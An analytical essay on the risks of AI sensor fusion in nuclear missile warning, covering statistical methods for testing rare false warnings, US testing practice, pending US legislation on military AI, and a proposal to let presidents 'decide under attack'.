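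For example, suppose the odds of a launch start at 1 to 100,000. If the infrared and radar data are each 1,000 times as likely with a launch as without one, together they raise the odds a millionfold, to 10 to 1, or a probability of 91 percent. The odds can also reach 10 to 1 when the radar finds nothing. If the infrared data are ten million times as likely with a launch, as estimated by the infrared model, they raise the odds to 100 to 1. The lack of an echo from a radar that would have detected a missile nine times in ten then cuts the odds tenfold, to 10 to 1.

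Both cases produce a fused score of 91 percent, so an officer who saw only that score could not tell them apart. Radar confirmed the attack in only one of them. In the other, a single overconfident model outweighed the radar's failure to find a missile.

Fusion software can show each sensor's evidence next to the combined score, and the software the Defense Innovation Unit was seeking in 2026 must at least report where its data came from. But an officer with a minute to decide may not open a second screen to check this information.

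### China's early-warning practice

Richter and Tom think this risk may be greater in China. They cite the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, which assessed that China has the satellites and radars to detect incoming intercontinental missiles and launch a counterstrike before those missiles explode. China could therefore require confirmation from both kinds of sensor, but Richter and Tom believe it probably does not. They think its planners prefer technical remedies for false alarms because a second confirmation takes time.

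The evidence comes mainly from Chinese publications. Some of the fusion methods mentioned earlier come from researchers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang. A 2020 military textbook stresses rapid response and says little about false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found more concern about missing a real attack than about reporting a false one, the reverse of the emphasis among US military analysts. The head of a Rocket Force research office was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

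Others in China have recognized the danger. In 2021, an expert writing in the military's official newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. In 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can coexist with dual phenomenology and that outsiders cannot judge China's rules with high confidence. The journal articles are especially weak evidence of those rules, because an engineer who publishes a recognition method has no reason to describe the rules for nuclear retaliation, which would be secret anyway. A Chinese analyst who relied on similar evidence could conclude from American plans for AI-driven fusion that the United States was abandoning its two-sensor rule.

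The evidence on priorities is stronger, because several kinds of sources suggest a preference for speed. Richter and Tom say they would change their assessment if they saw signs that commanders treat fused results only as advice, that each type of sensor has its own algorithms, or that political leaders are discussing false alarms more. They found few such signs, though the first two might never appear in open publications.

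### Separate algorithms for each sensor type

If the algorithms were separate, one would assess only infrared data and the other only radar data. Each would record its result before receiving the other's. A satellite could still direct the radar's search, but the radar would report whether it had lowered its detection threshold. Fusion software could combine the data to calculate the missile's path and likely target, but commanders would count only the two separate results as confirmation.

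This arrangement would expose the 91 percent case in which the radar had found nothing. It would not help if the two programs shared a faulty library or simulator, and buying them from different companies might not help much either. In a test of AI fact-checkers, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different family of models shared just as many errors with the system it checked as one from the same family. How much a checker helped depended on how much its errors differed from that system's. Developers of warning software would similarly have to run both programs on recordings of the same events and count the errors they share.

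Using separate simulators for the two kinds of sensor would remove one source of shared error, but building independent threat libraries may be impossible. If a country has flown a new missile only twice, both libraries would contain the same few observations and perhaps the same wrong guess about them.

A more dependable way to keep the programs different is to leave machine learning out of one of them. A radar's software can use the laws of motion, without training data, to calculate where an object will land, as Thule's computers were designed to do. It would find no impact point for a space rocket that had reached orbit, even if an infrared model had classified the rocket as a missile. This check would come late for a rocket still under power, because its final path depends on when its engine stops.

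## Testing for false warnings that should almost never happen

A test lasting a few months can measure how often a warning system produces false tracks, because crews dismiss thousands of them a month. False warnings to commanders should occur years or decades apart, so the same test would probably record none. A system that issues one every two years on average has a 78 percent chance of issuing none during a six-month test.

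Most published work on testing for rare errors concerns aircraft, nuclear reactors, self-driving cars and astronomy. The same statistical methods apply to missile warning, though their assumptions may not hold there. There is much less public evidence about how the US military tests its warning software, and most of it comes from announcements, audits and policy documents.

### Thirty years without a false warning

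Suppose false warnings occur at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. After T years without a false warning, therefore,

95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate = 3 ÷ T

To show that a system produces fewer than one false warning in ten years, its developers would have to run it for about 30 years without any.

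| Rate to be shown | Years needed with no false warning | Years needed if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Below one a year | 3 | 4.7 |
| Below one in 10 years | 30 | 47 |
| Below one in 100 years | 300 | 470 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 percent means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean run. It does not mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. Good systems can also fail the test. One that averages one false warning a century, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one in 30 years.

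The same reasoning applies to separate trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that it takes 29 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 10 percent, 299 to show one below 1 percent, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1 percent. The trials must be independent and resemble real operation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the problem as a prediction. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system,

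chance of no failure in the next t years = T ÷ (T + t)

Ten clean years give only an even chance of ten more. Thirty clean years raise that chance to 75 percent.

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets than one false warning in ten years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One false warning in ten years is about one in 88,000 hours, which is in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability.

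But 30 years is still longer than some of the hardware will last. According to GAO, the Space Development Agency's new satellites need replacing after about five years, and the agency plans to order a new group every two years.

Running several copies of the software at once shortens a test only if each copy receives different data. Thirty computers that process one satellite's images for a year provide one year of evidence. Thirty satellites covering different regions provide more, but a one-year test still includes only one autumn equinox, the time of year when the 1983 alarm occurred.

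### Why an update weakens the record

Warning software is unlikely to stay unchanged for 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long failure-free run can rule this out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly requires test evidence to come from the version of the software that the reliability claim covers. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so it is difficult to argue that an update affected only one kind of scene.

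Fixing errors also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from tests of a command-and-control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times the updated estimate after 130. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

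Developers need not discard all earlier evidence after an update. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with limited prior knowledge and makes the worst assumption consistent with that knowledge. Suppose engineers have good grounds for being 90 percent sure that a new version produces at most one false warning a century. The worst assumption about the other 10 percent is that the rate is just above one in ten years, because that would be the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. After T clean years,

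chance that the rate is acceptable = 0.9 × e^(−0.01T) ÷ [0.9 × e^(−0.01T) + 0.1 × e^(−0.1T)]

This reaches 95 percent after about eight years instead of 30. Engineers who start out only 50 percent sure need about 33 years, so weak prior knowledge saves no time.

The 90 percent is hard to justify, even with a good record on similar projects. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer with no other information who has seen n successes in n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90 percent would take eight similar projects, all successful. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing confidence from a simple safety subsystem that avoids machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The radar calculation of an impact point could have that role in missile warning.

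The records must also distinguish false warnings from missed launches. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when records count failures without giving their type, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if they try to use the records cautiously.

Engineers disagree about what to conclude from these limits. In a 2011 article looking back at *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini write that some experts think using failure probabilities for software tempts people to delude themselves. Others argue that because such low probabilities cannot be proven, software should be certified by good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups, because without probabilities nobody can say which practices make accidents less likely.

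Their 1993 paper also suggests designing the surrounding system so that no program needs to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed a claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants also had separate safety mechanisms. By the same reasoning, a government could rely on people and a second kind of sensor to catch software errors it cannot rule out.

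### What recordings and simulated launches can reveal

Replaying recorded data through new software is much faster than waiting for new data. At 6,500 events a month, the rate Sodders reported for Space Force crews, 30 years would produce about 2.3 million events. A computer that needs a tenth of a second per event could process them in less than three days. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems like this, which receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test.

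Obtaining 30 years of suitable recordings is harder. If the archive contains only tracks, developers can test a new track filter on it, but not a new detector that needs the original images. Replay also cannot show what the sensors would have recorded if the new software had been running. For example, a new infrared model might have directed a radar to an area for which no recording exists.

Testing also requires knowing the right answer for every event. In the 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers have made long simulated tests practical, which makes doubts about the test setup and the "oracle" more important. The oracle judges whether each output is correct. If the old software's verdicts serve as the oracle, the test will count the old software's mistakes as correct answers.

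Inserting simulated launches into recorded backgrounds mainly tests whether the software misses missiles. Developers need this test even when false warnings are their main concern, because software that never reported anything would produce no false warnings. If the software detects all 299 launches in a varied simulated set, developers can estimate that its miss rate is below 1 percent for launches of that kind, provided the simulation is accurate.

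Engineers can run new software beside the old on live data, without sending the new program's output to commanders, to test it against current weather, sensor wear and new objects. They can investigate each case in which the two programs disagree, but they will miss errors that both make. A full year would cover every season, but a year without a false warning only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three a year.

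A learned replacement is especially hard to judge because it is meant to behave differently from the old system. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the risk of a new alarm system would be relatively easy to assess only if it copied the old one almost perfectly, because the overall danger depends on its false alarms, its missed alarms and how operators respond to each.

Developers can run the system on a collection of past false tracks to check whether known errors have returned. The collection could include Moon echoes, sunlit clouds, falling rocket bodies and interference between radars. Developers should keep some of these cases out of training, or the network may learn the particular recordings rather than the type of error. Even a perfect result would not show how often the system gives false warnings, because the collection contains only errors that someone has noticed.

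Developers can also create conditions that the archive lacks. They can freeze one sensor's data, delay another's, add defective pixels or shift a satellite's pointing by half a pixel, then check whether the software reports a missile or a fault. To test for distribution shift, they can leave a whole category of data, such as clouds under a low Sun, out of training and use it only for testing. These tests show how the software fails but not how often it will, because nobody knows how often each condition will occur. They also leave out any condition that nobody thinks of, as happened with the radar echoes from the Moon that caused the false warning at Thule.

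### Counting coincidences by shifting the clock

Astronomers can estimate some very low false-alarm rates from a short recording. The LIGO observatories at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, use lasers to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. A wave reaches both sites within 10 milliseconds, so a signal at only one is probably noise. Noise can also appear at both by chance, and the astronomers needed to know how often this happens.

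They shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. A shift of a tenth of a second is longer than a wave takes to travel between the sites, so any match in the shifted data has to be a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts produces a large sample of chance matches. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015) gives the total amount of simulated observing time as

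background time = T² ÷ δ

where T is the length of the recording and δ is the interval between shifts. Sixteen days is about 1.4 million seconds. With shifts of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives about 600,000 years.

The first detected gravitational wave arrived on September 14, 2015. According to *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016), about ten million time shifts of the data produced 608,000 years of background, and no chance match was as strong as the real signal. Because the astronomers had divided their search into three classes, they divided the background time by three, which gave a false-alarm rate below one in 203,000 years. The second-strongest event in the same data was much less convincing, with a rate of one in 2.3 years.

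The 608,000 years all came from the same 16 days, so the method covers a huge number of ways the recorded noise could have matched, but not types of noise that never occurred in those days. Astronomers used a separate search to partly check the assumption that the recorded noise was representative. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes 1.6 million shifted copies, equivalent to 67,400 years, in which the false-alarm rates did not depend on the size of the shift or when the data were collected.

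Missile-warning developers could shift infrared records in time against radar records and count how often false tracks match. No public test of a missile-warning system appears to have used this method. The shift would have to exceed the gap between satellite and radar detection, about 12 minutes for a missile over the Pole. Shifting by whole days would be better because it keeps the time of day the same, and sunlight causes more false detections at certain times of day. One year of records, shifted by one day at a time, would provide about 364 years of background. If no convincing match appeared, the 3 ÷ T rule would suggest a false-match rate below about one in 120 years, although the shifted copies reuse the same data and are not fully independent.

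Real events can distort the count of false matches. *GW150914* (2016), named after a gravitational-wave signal, reports that when the detectors' records were shifted in time, the real signal in one sometimes matched noise in the other, which added strong false matches to the background. Developers of missile-warning systems would likewise have to decide whether to remove known launches before shifting their records.

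A more serious problem for missile warning is that shifting the records separates false detections that share a cause. In the earlier example, time-shifting would count only chance matches and give an estimate of one joint false warning every 26,000 years, even though the shared cause produces one every century.

LIGO has to consider a shared cause of this kind. Lightning produces magnetic disturbances that travel around the world, and *Stochastic Gravitational Wave Backgrounds* (2018) reports that they appear at several detector sites at the same time and could affect searches for short signals. They do not seem to cast doubt on the first detection. *Schumann resonance transients and the search for gravitational waves* (2017) explains that even strong distant lightning usually does not produce a strong signal in the detectors. The disturbances matter more in searches for a faint, continuous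 background of waves, where longer observation cannot reduce the error they cause, according to *Correlated magnetic noise in global networks of gravitational-wave interferometers* (2013).

Astronomers have therefore installed magnetometers to monitor magnetic noise that could affect both detectors. In *Coherent injection of magnetic noise and its impact on gravitational-wave searches* (2025), a team introduced matching noise at both LIGO sites to measure its effect. A comparable missile-warning test could give the infrared and radar software the same faulty clock signal, or data from a space rocket that appears in neither training set, and check whether both report an attack.

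Ordinary testing is a poor way to prove that two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would almost never fail together. If a shared fault made them fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* assumes only that the chance of both programs failing is no higher than the chance that the more reliable one fails.

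### What a large fleet of cars reveals

Cars provide much more field evidence than missile-warning systems can. Many have driver-assistance software that brakes for obstacles, and drivers sometimes report sudden braking when nothing is in the way. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. By May, it had received 758.

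If all 416,000 cars had been on the road for the full nine months, the first 354 complaints would amount to one for every 880 years of car use. At that rate, a manufacturer that tested 100 cars for a year would have had about an 11 percent chance of receiving even one complaint, while the full fleet produced more than one a day. If a warning satellite made an error once every 880 years on average, a group of ten would produce one about every 88 years.

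The complaints do not measure the false-detection rate, because some of the cars entered service during the nine months, many drivers never complain, and publicity can prompt others to complain. A complaint also does not establish why a car braked. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show whether the braking was necessary. Investigators have to use recorded data to reconstruct what would probably have happened without the braking.

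An earlier government-sponsored field study of connected cars kept better records. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, researchers recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, together with video, and classified alerts as valid, false or missed. Missile-warning developers could keep similar records of every event that crews examine, including the original sensor data. Engineers could then learn more from each of the few errors they observe, even without hundreds of thousands of satellites to collect data from.

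### How the United States tests warning software

The FORGE ground system is the best-documented recent case of new warning software being accepted. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted the system's hardware in April 2024 and its software in September 2025. Space Systems Command says that the software gives operators more accurate messages and that former and current operators helped develop it. Neither its announcement nor the one from Space Operations Command gives the acceptance criteria, the length of the trial or a false-warning rate, so both are weak evidence of how reliable the software is.

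FORGE's developers also plan continuous updates, which Space Operations Command presents as a way to respond quickly to new threats. Frequent updates can correct errors sooner, but they limit the evidence available for each version. If developers replaced the software every three months and a version produced no false warnings, they could conclude only that its rate was below 12 a year. They could justify a stronger claim by showing that evidence from earlier versions still applied.

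According to GAO's audit of the new low-orbit satellites, the Space Development Agency scaled back its test program. It had planned a combined demonstration for late 2022, in which satellites would detect an advanced missile without being told where to look, then pass the track through other satellites to the ground. By July 2024, the agency had replaced this with separate demonstrations, partly because calibrating the satellites in orbit took longer than expected. In one of them, satellites tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight. By the formula for trials, one success only puts the miss rate below 95 percent, and it gives no information about false tracks.

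Officials from the military commands that will use the data told GAO that the agency had not asked for their feedback on these missile-tracking demonstrations. GAO also found that the agency relied on contractors' informal assessments of how mature their technology was and rated each satellite as a single unit, so a high rating could hide immature software on board. These findings concern satellites still in development, not the SBIRS satellites that crews rely on now.

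In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual with rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests with real users under realistic conditions. These rules do not show that any particular warning program has passed a test.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. The office oversees tests that the military services carry out, so the cut did not end testing, but it left fewer independent experts to question the services' plans and results. The squadron accepted FORGE's software four months after the order. No public evidence connects the two events, and the effect of the cuts on missile-warning tests is unclear.

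Some of the most relevant tests have only been proposed. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends testing AI for nuclear command on data like those it would receive in use, though such data may be secret. It also recommends tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. For missile warning, testers could insert realistic false tracks into exercises and count how many the crews reported as attacks. If crews rejected all of 299 varied false tracks, testers could put their acceptance rate below 1 percent for tracks like those. Crews who knew they were in an exercise might be more suspicious than usual, so their acceptance rate in real operations could be higher.

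## US rules and proposals on AI in nuclear warning

No public US rule appears to limit how often warning software may falsely report an attack. The published rules and proposals mainly cover who decides to launch a nuclear weapon, how much autonomy weapons may have, and how reliable military AI should be in general. The detailed standards that developers of warning systems must meet are probably secret.

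The legal force of these texts depends on their wording. "Shall" normally creates a duty. A "sense of Congress" is an opinion with no legal force, and a "statement of policy" declares a goal without requiring any official to take a specific action.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to authorize military programs and set rules for the Pentagon. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is the passage closest to nuclear warning. It opens with a sense of Congress that concerns security more than accuracy. It states that AI could strengthen the security of "early warning networks", but that particular care is needed to keep AI from making the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

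The section then states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ...". The list does not include false warnings. The principle of human action also applies late in the process, when people carry out a decision the president has already made, perhaps on the basis of a warning.

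The statute uses the word "should", but the summary attached to an unofficial online copy states that the section "requires" AI not to compromise these safeguards.

The fiscal 2026 act contains stronger language on military AI in general. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 requires a security and governance policy for all AI and machine-learning systems the Pentagon uses. The policy must address data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Section 1533 directs the defense secretary to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures.

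The Pentagon must write these rules, but it will decide what they contain. A performance standard for warning software, for example, may or may not set a maximum false-warning rate. None of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes is specific to nuclear warning.

Section 1535 creates a committee to study advanced AI. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the legislation as calling for an assessment of "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". An override would help a warning crew only if they had reason to doubt the warning.

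### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The word "shall" makes the order binding on the agencies, but a closing clause prevents anyone from enforcing it in court.

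The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". A radar that mistook the Moon for missiles could meet that definition if the given conditions did not include the Moon. The memorandum's definition of robustness is more useful for warning because it covers performance "outside intended operating conditions". But it requires only "a level of performance" and gives no number.

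The need for testing also conflicts with the memorandum's requirements for speed. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make the most advanced commercial models available "without delay", but showing that false warnings are rare enough could take decades, as explained earlier. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, which they may keep classified.

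The public text never mentions nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex that may mention them. The omission is therefore weak evidence that no nuclear rule exists.

The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, National Security Memorandum 25, "and associated guidance". The framework issued with the 2024 memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extended the rule to warning, while section 1638 mentions only execution. Unless the classified annex or another policy preserves that wording, the public rules now cover less of the path from sensor to president than they did in 2024. Even the 2024 wording required only that a person take part, not that the person have any evidence apart from the software's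 output.

### Does a warning system count as a weapon?

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update its directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive, last revised in January 2023, requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

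*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the U.S. Congress's fiscal 2026 act, requires the defense secretary to report waivers of the directive's rules. The Institute for Law & AI counts it among the act's notable AI provisions. The provision can affect warning software only if the directive covers such software.

A warning satellite's software reports launches but doesn't fire weapons, so a directive on weapon systems probably doesn't cover it. It is less clear whether the directive applies when the same software sends targets to missile-defense interceptors. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That definition could cover the fusion software that the Defense Innovation Unit was seeking in 2026, if the military connected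 it to interceptors, but it would not cover a program that only alerts NORAD that an attack has begun.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A pending U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, or engage targets without further intervention". The "or" makes this broad, since identifying targets would be enough. But the definition applies only to "a weapon system", so software that identifies incoming missiles for a warning crew would be covered only if it counted as a weapon.

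### The pending fiscal 2027 texts

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would turn part of this policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Unlike the policy in section 1638, the ban would be binding, but it would cover only that decision.

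Other parts of the draft could be more useful against false warnings. Systems under the new rules would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If warning software were included, engineers could study false tracks that crews had caught in time. Those rules are for autonomous weapons and military AI. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force", but a warning report is not itself a use of force.

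The draft would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for that office, which lost about half its staff in 2025.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill comes closer to covering warning software. The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) defines "high-consequence" AI as uses that the defense secretary designates as especially risky, "including any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" (NC3). Early warning is normally considered part of NC3. The definition leaves it unclear whether every NC3 use would qualify automatically or whether the secretary would have to designate each one.

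The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. As of November 17, 2026, Congress had not yet negotiated and passed a final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Force of the wording | Application to warning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | Law | Opinion and policy ("should") | Mentions the security of warning networks, not false warnings |
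| Sections 1512 and 1533, fiscal 2026 act | Law | Duty to write rules | Depends on what the Pentagon writes |
| June 2026 memorandum | In force | Order to agencies ("shall") | Covers all AI the agencies adopt, with no numerical limits |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, update ordered | Binding within the Pentagon | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | Pending | Would prohibit AI launch decisions | Ban stops at the decision; other rules might apply |
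| Gillibrand bill | Pending | Would define high-consequence uses | Probably included as part of NC3 |

### What human control of launch leaves open

The most widely supported rule is that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this for the United States and China in November 2024. Their statement was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it did not cover the software that produces warnings.

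Critics of relying on this rule make a short argument:

1. The rules leave the decision to launch with a person.
2. That person relies on warnings that software has processed.
3. A false warning can therefore shape the decision even if everyone obeys the rules.

The main objection to the claim that one faulty model could start a war is that the president does not act on a satellite's report alone. A crew, the Missile Warning Center, NORAD and senior officers all assess the report first, and US practice calls for confirmation by a second kind of sensor. These checks worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers rejected false data within minutes.

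However, the number of layers is a poor measure of protection. Suppose each of three layers passes one in ten false reports. If each has its own evidence, only one false report in 1,000 passes all three. If the second and third receive only the first layer's output, they have no new evidence for rejecting a false report, and one in ten may pass all three. In 1979, officers could check directly with the sensor sites. Officers who received a single fused score would have less to check, and automation bias could make them less inclined to check it.

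People can also use knowledge that no sensor supplies, such as whether there is a political crisis. That knowledge can help them correct a false warning, or it can make the warning more convincing. If a false warning reached the president once a century on average and a real attack came once in 1,000 years, ten out of 11 warnings would be false. If a crisis made an attack 100 times as likely and the rate of false warnings stayed the same, ten out of 11 would be real. But that rate might rise too, because a site commander can drop the second release action in a crisis, when people would be most likely to believe a mistake.

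A false warning is unlikely to reach the president unchallenged, but a rule requiring human control of the launch decision does not by itself ensure that someone challenges the warning. The rule still prevents a false detection from triggering an automatic launch, and it allows a person with contrary evidence to refuse to act.

The Pentagon said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The June memorandum similarly places accountability within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. An operator who cannot inspect the data behind a warning would be responsible for a judgment that the software had largely made.

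A rule on the warning itself could require that commanders receive the infrared and radar results separately and be told when the two disagree. It could also require developers to report a tested false-warning rate for each new version of the software. Neither requirement appears in the public texts of the US rules and proposals.

### A risk assessment for nuclear command

The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes assessing AI before the military adds it to NC3. It starts from an argument similar to the critics', that section 1638 protects human action in carrying out the president's decision, but AI creates problems that go beyond whether a person stays in the loop. The memo states that simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors, but it doesn't name a system.

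Five organizations would write the framework: Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and two Pentagon policy offices, one of them for nuclear deterrence. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. AI that informs decisions within minutes would face stricter oversight than, for example, AI that models how warheads age.

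The assessments would cover false content generated by AI, how operators use AI, and security against attack. Simulated attacks would test both the software and its operators, because an adversary who corrupted the training data could distort warnings long afterward.

The section on false content would need the most revision to suit missile warning. The memo draws its list of risks largely from guidance on generative AI and describes "confabulations" as false content that such systems present confidently in response to prompts. A network that searches infrared images receives no prompts, and a benchmark for chatbot errors would not measure its mistakes. The framework could instead require the tests described earlier for unfamiliar backgrounds and shared errors.

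The proposal also does not specify who could stop a system that performed badly. The memo calls for a guidance document but sets no passing score. Strategic Command knows the operating conditions best, but it would be assessing software that its own forces want to use. An independent office with authority to delay acceptance would make the results harder to ignore.

The memo would also give DARPA and the digital office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Pentagon's and the Energy Department's nuclear programs. The law does not fix the council's subcommittees, so the council could add the two agencies to them without Congress. Full membership would presumably require a change in the law. In either role, their experts could raise problems while a design was still cheap to change, a chance the Patriot program failed to give its soldiers.

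Parts of the framework could use existing authority. The assessment team required by section 1533 must already write standards and testing procedures, and these could include a chapter on nuclear warning.

### Deciding under attack

The other proposal is meant to make false warnings less dangerous, on the assumption that some will get through. The United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after a warning but before the incoming warheads arrive. An enemy knows where the missile silos are, so the president might have only minutes to launch the missiles before they are destroyed. They cannot be recalled after launch.

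Falcone and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023 that they call "decide under attack". The president could respond to a warning with an order that takes effect later and can be cancelled before then. In the earlier timeline for a missile flying over the Pole, officers finish their assessment with ten minutes left. If the order took effect some minutes after the predicted impact, the president could first learn whether any warheads had exploded. The absence of explosions would show that the warning was false, whatever had caused it.

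The choice has four possible outcomes:

| | Launch before impact | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Real warning** | The land-based missiles are used before they can be destroyed | Many land-based missiles are lost; submarines and other surviving forces can retaliate |
| **False warning** | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake | No attack arrives, and the president cancels the order |

A simple calculation shows how sure a president would need to be. Let F be the harm from launching on a false warning and W the extra harm from waiting during a real attack. Launching at once does less expected harm only if

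probability that the warning is real > F ÷ (F + W)

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 20 times as bad as losing the land-based missiles in a war that has already begun, launching is justified only when the warning is more than 95 percent likely to be real. The 91 percent score in the earlier fusion example would be too low, even if it was well calibrated. People who consider the loss of the missiles more serious would accept a lower probability. If the two harms were equal, any probability above 50 percent would justify launching.

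Critics can object that waiting puts more than the missiles at risk, because an attack might kill the president or cut communications before any retaliation. An order given in advance would partly address this, because it could take effect without further contact. But if the order takes effect unless someone cancels it, the cancellation might not arrive. After a false warning, no warheads have hit the communications network, so the cancellation should normally get through. The exception would be a fault that both produced the warning and disrupted communications, which is conceivable because the June 1980 fault was in communications equipment.

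Requiring a second order to confirm the first would prevent an accidental launch of this kind. It would also let an enemy block retaliation by killing everyone who could give the second order.

Another objection is that an announced policy of waiting might weaken deterrence. An enemy gains little by attacking the silos if it believes that the United States will fire its land-based missiles before they can be hit. If it expects the United States to wait, such an attack might be more tempting. Supporters can reply that submarines at sea could still destroy the attacker's country, but this depends on the submarines staying hidden. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that AI able to find or track nuclear forces could make countries doubt their ability to retaliate. Success in tracking submarines would make waiting riskier.

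Whether waiting is safer than launching under attack depends on how much waiting weakens deterrence. Suppose that under a launch-under-attack policy, a mistaken war would happen once in 2,000 years and a deliberate attack once in 5,000 years. If both wars are equally bad and waiting prevents all the mistaken ones, waiting does more harm overall only if it makes deliberate attacks more than 3.5 times as frequent. Nobody knows the real rates, which is largely why the dispute persists.

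Presidents might also be more willing to give an order they could cancel. Suppose they would order an irrevocable launch on 10 percent of convincing false warnings, but a cancellable one on 50 percent. If 1 percent of cancellations failed, the share of these warnings that led to war would still fall from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. The cancellable order would be more dangerous only if more than 20 percent of cancellations failed.
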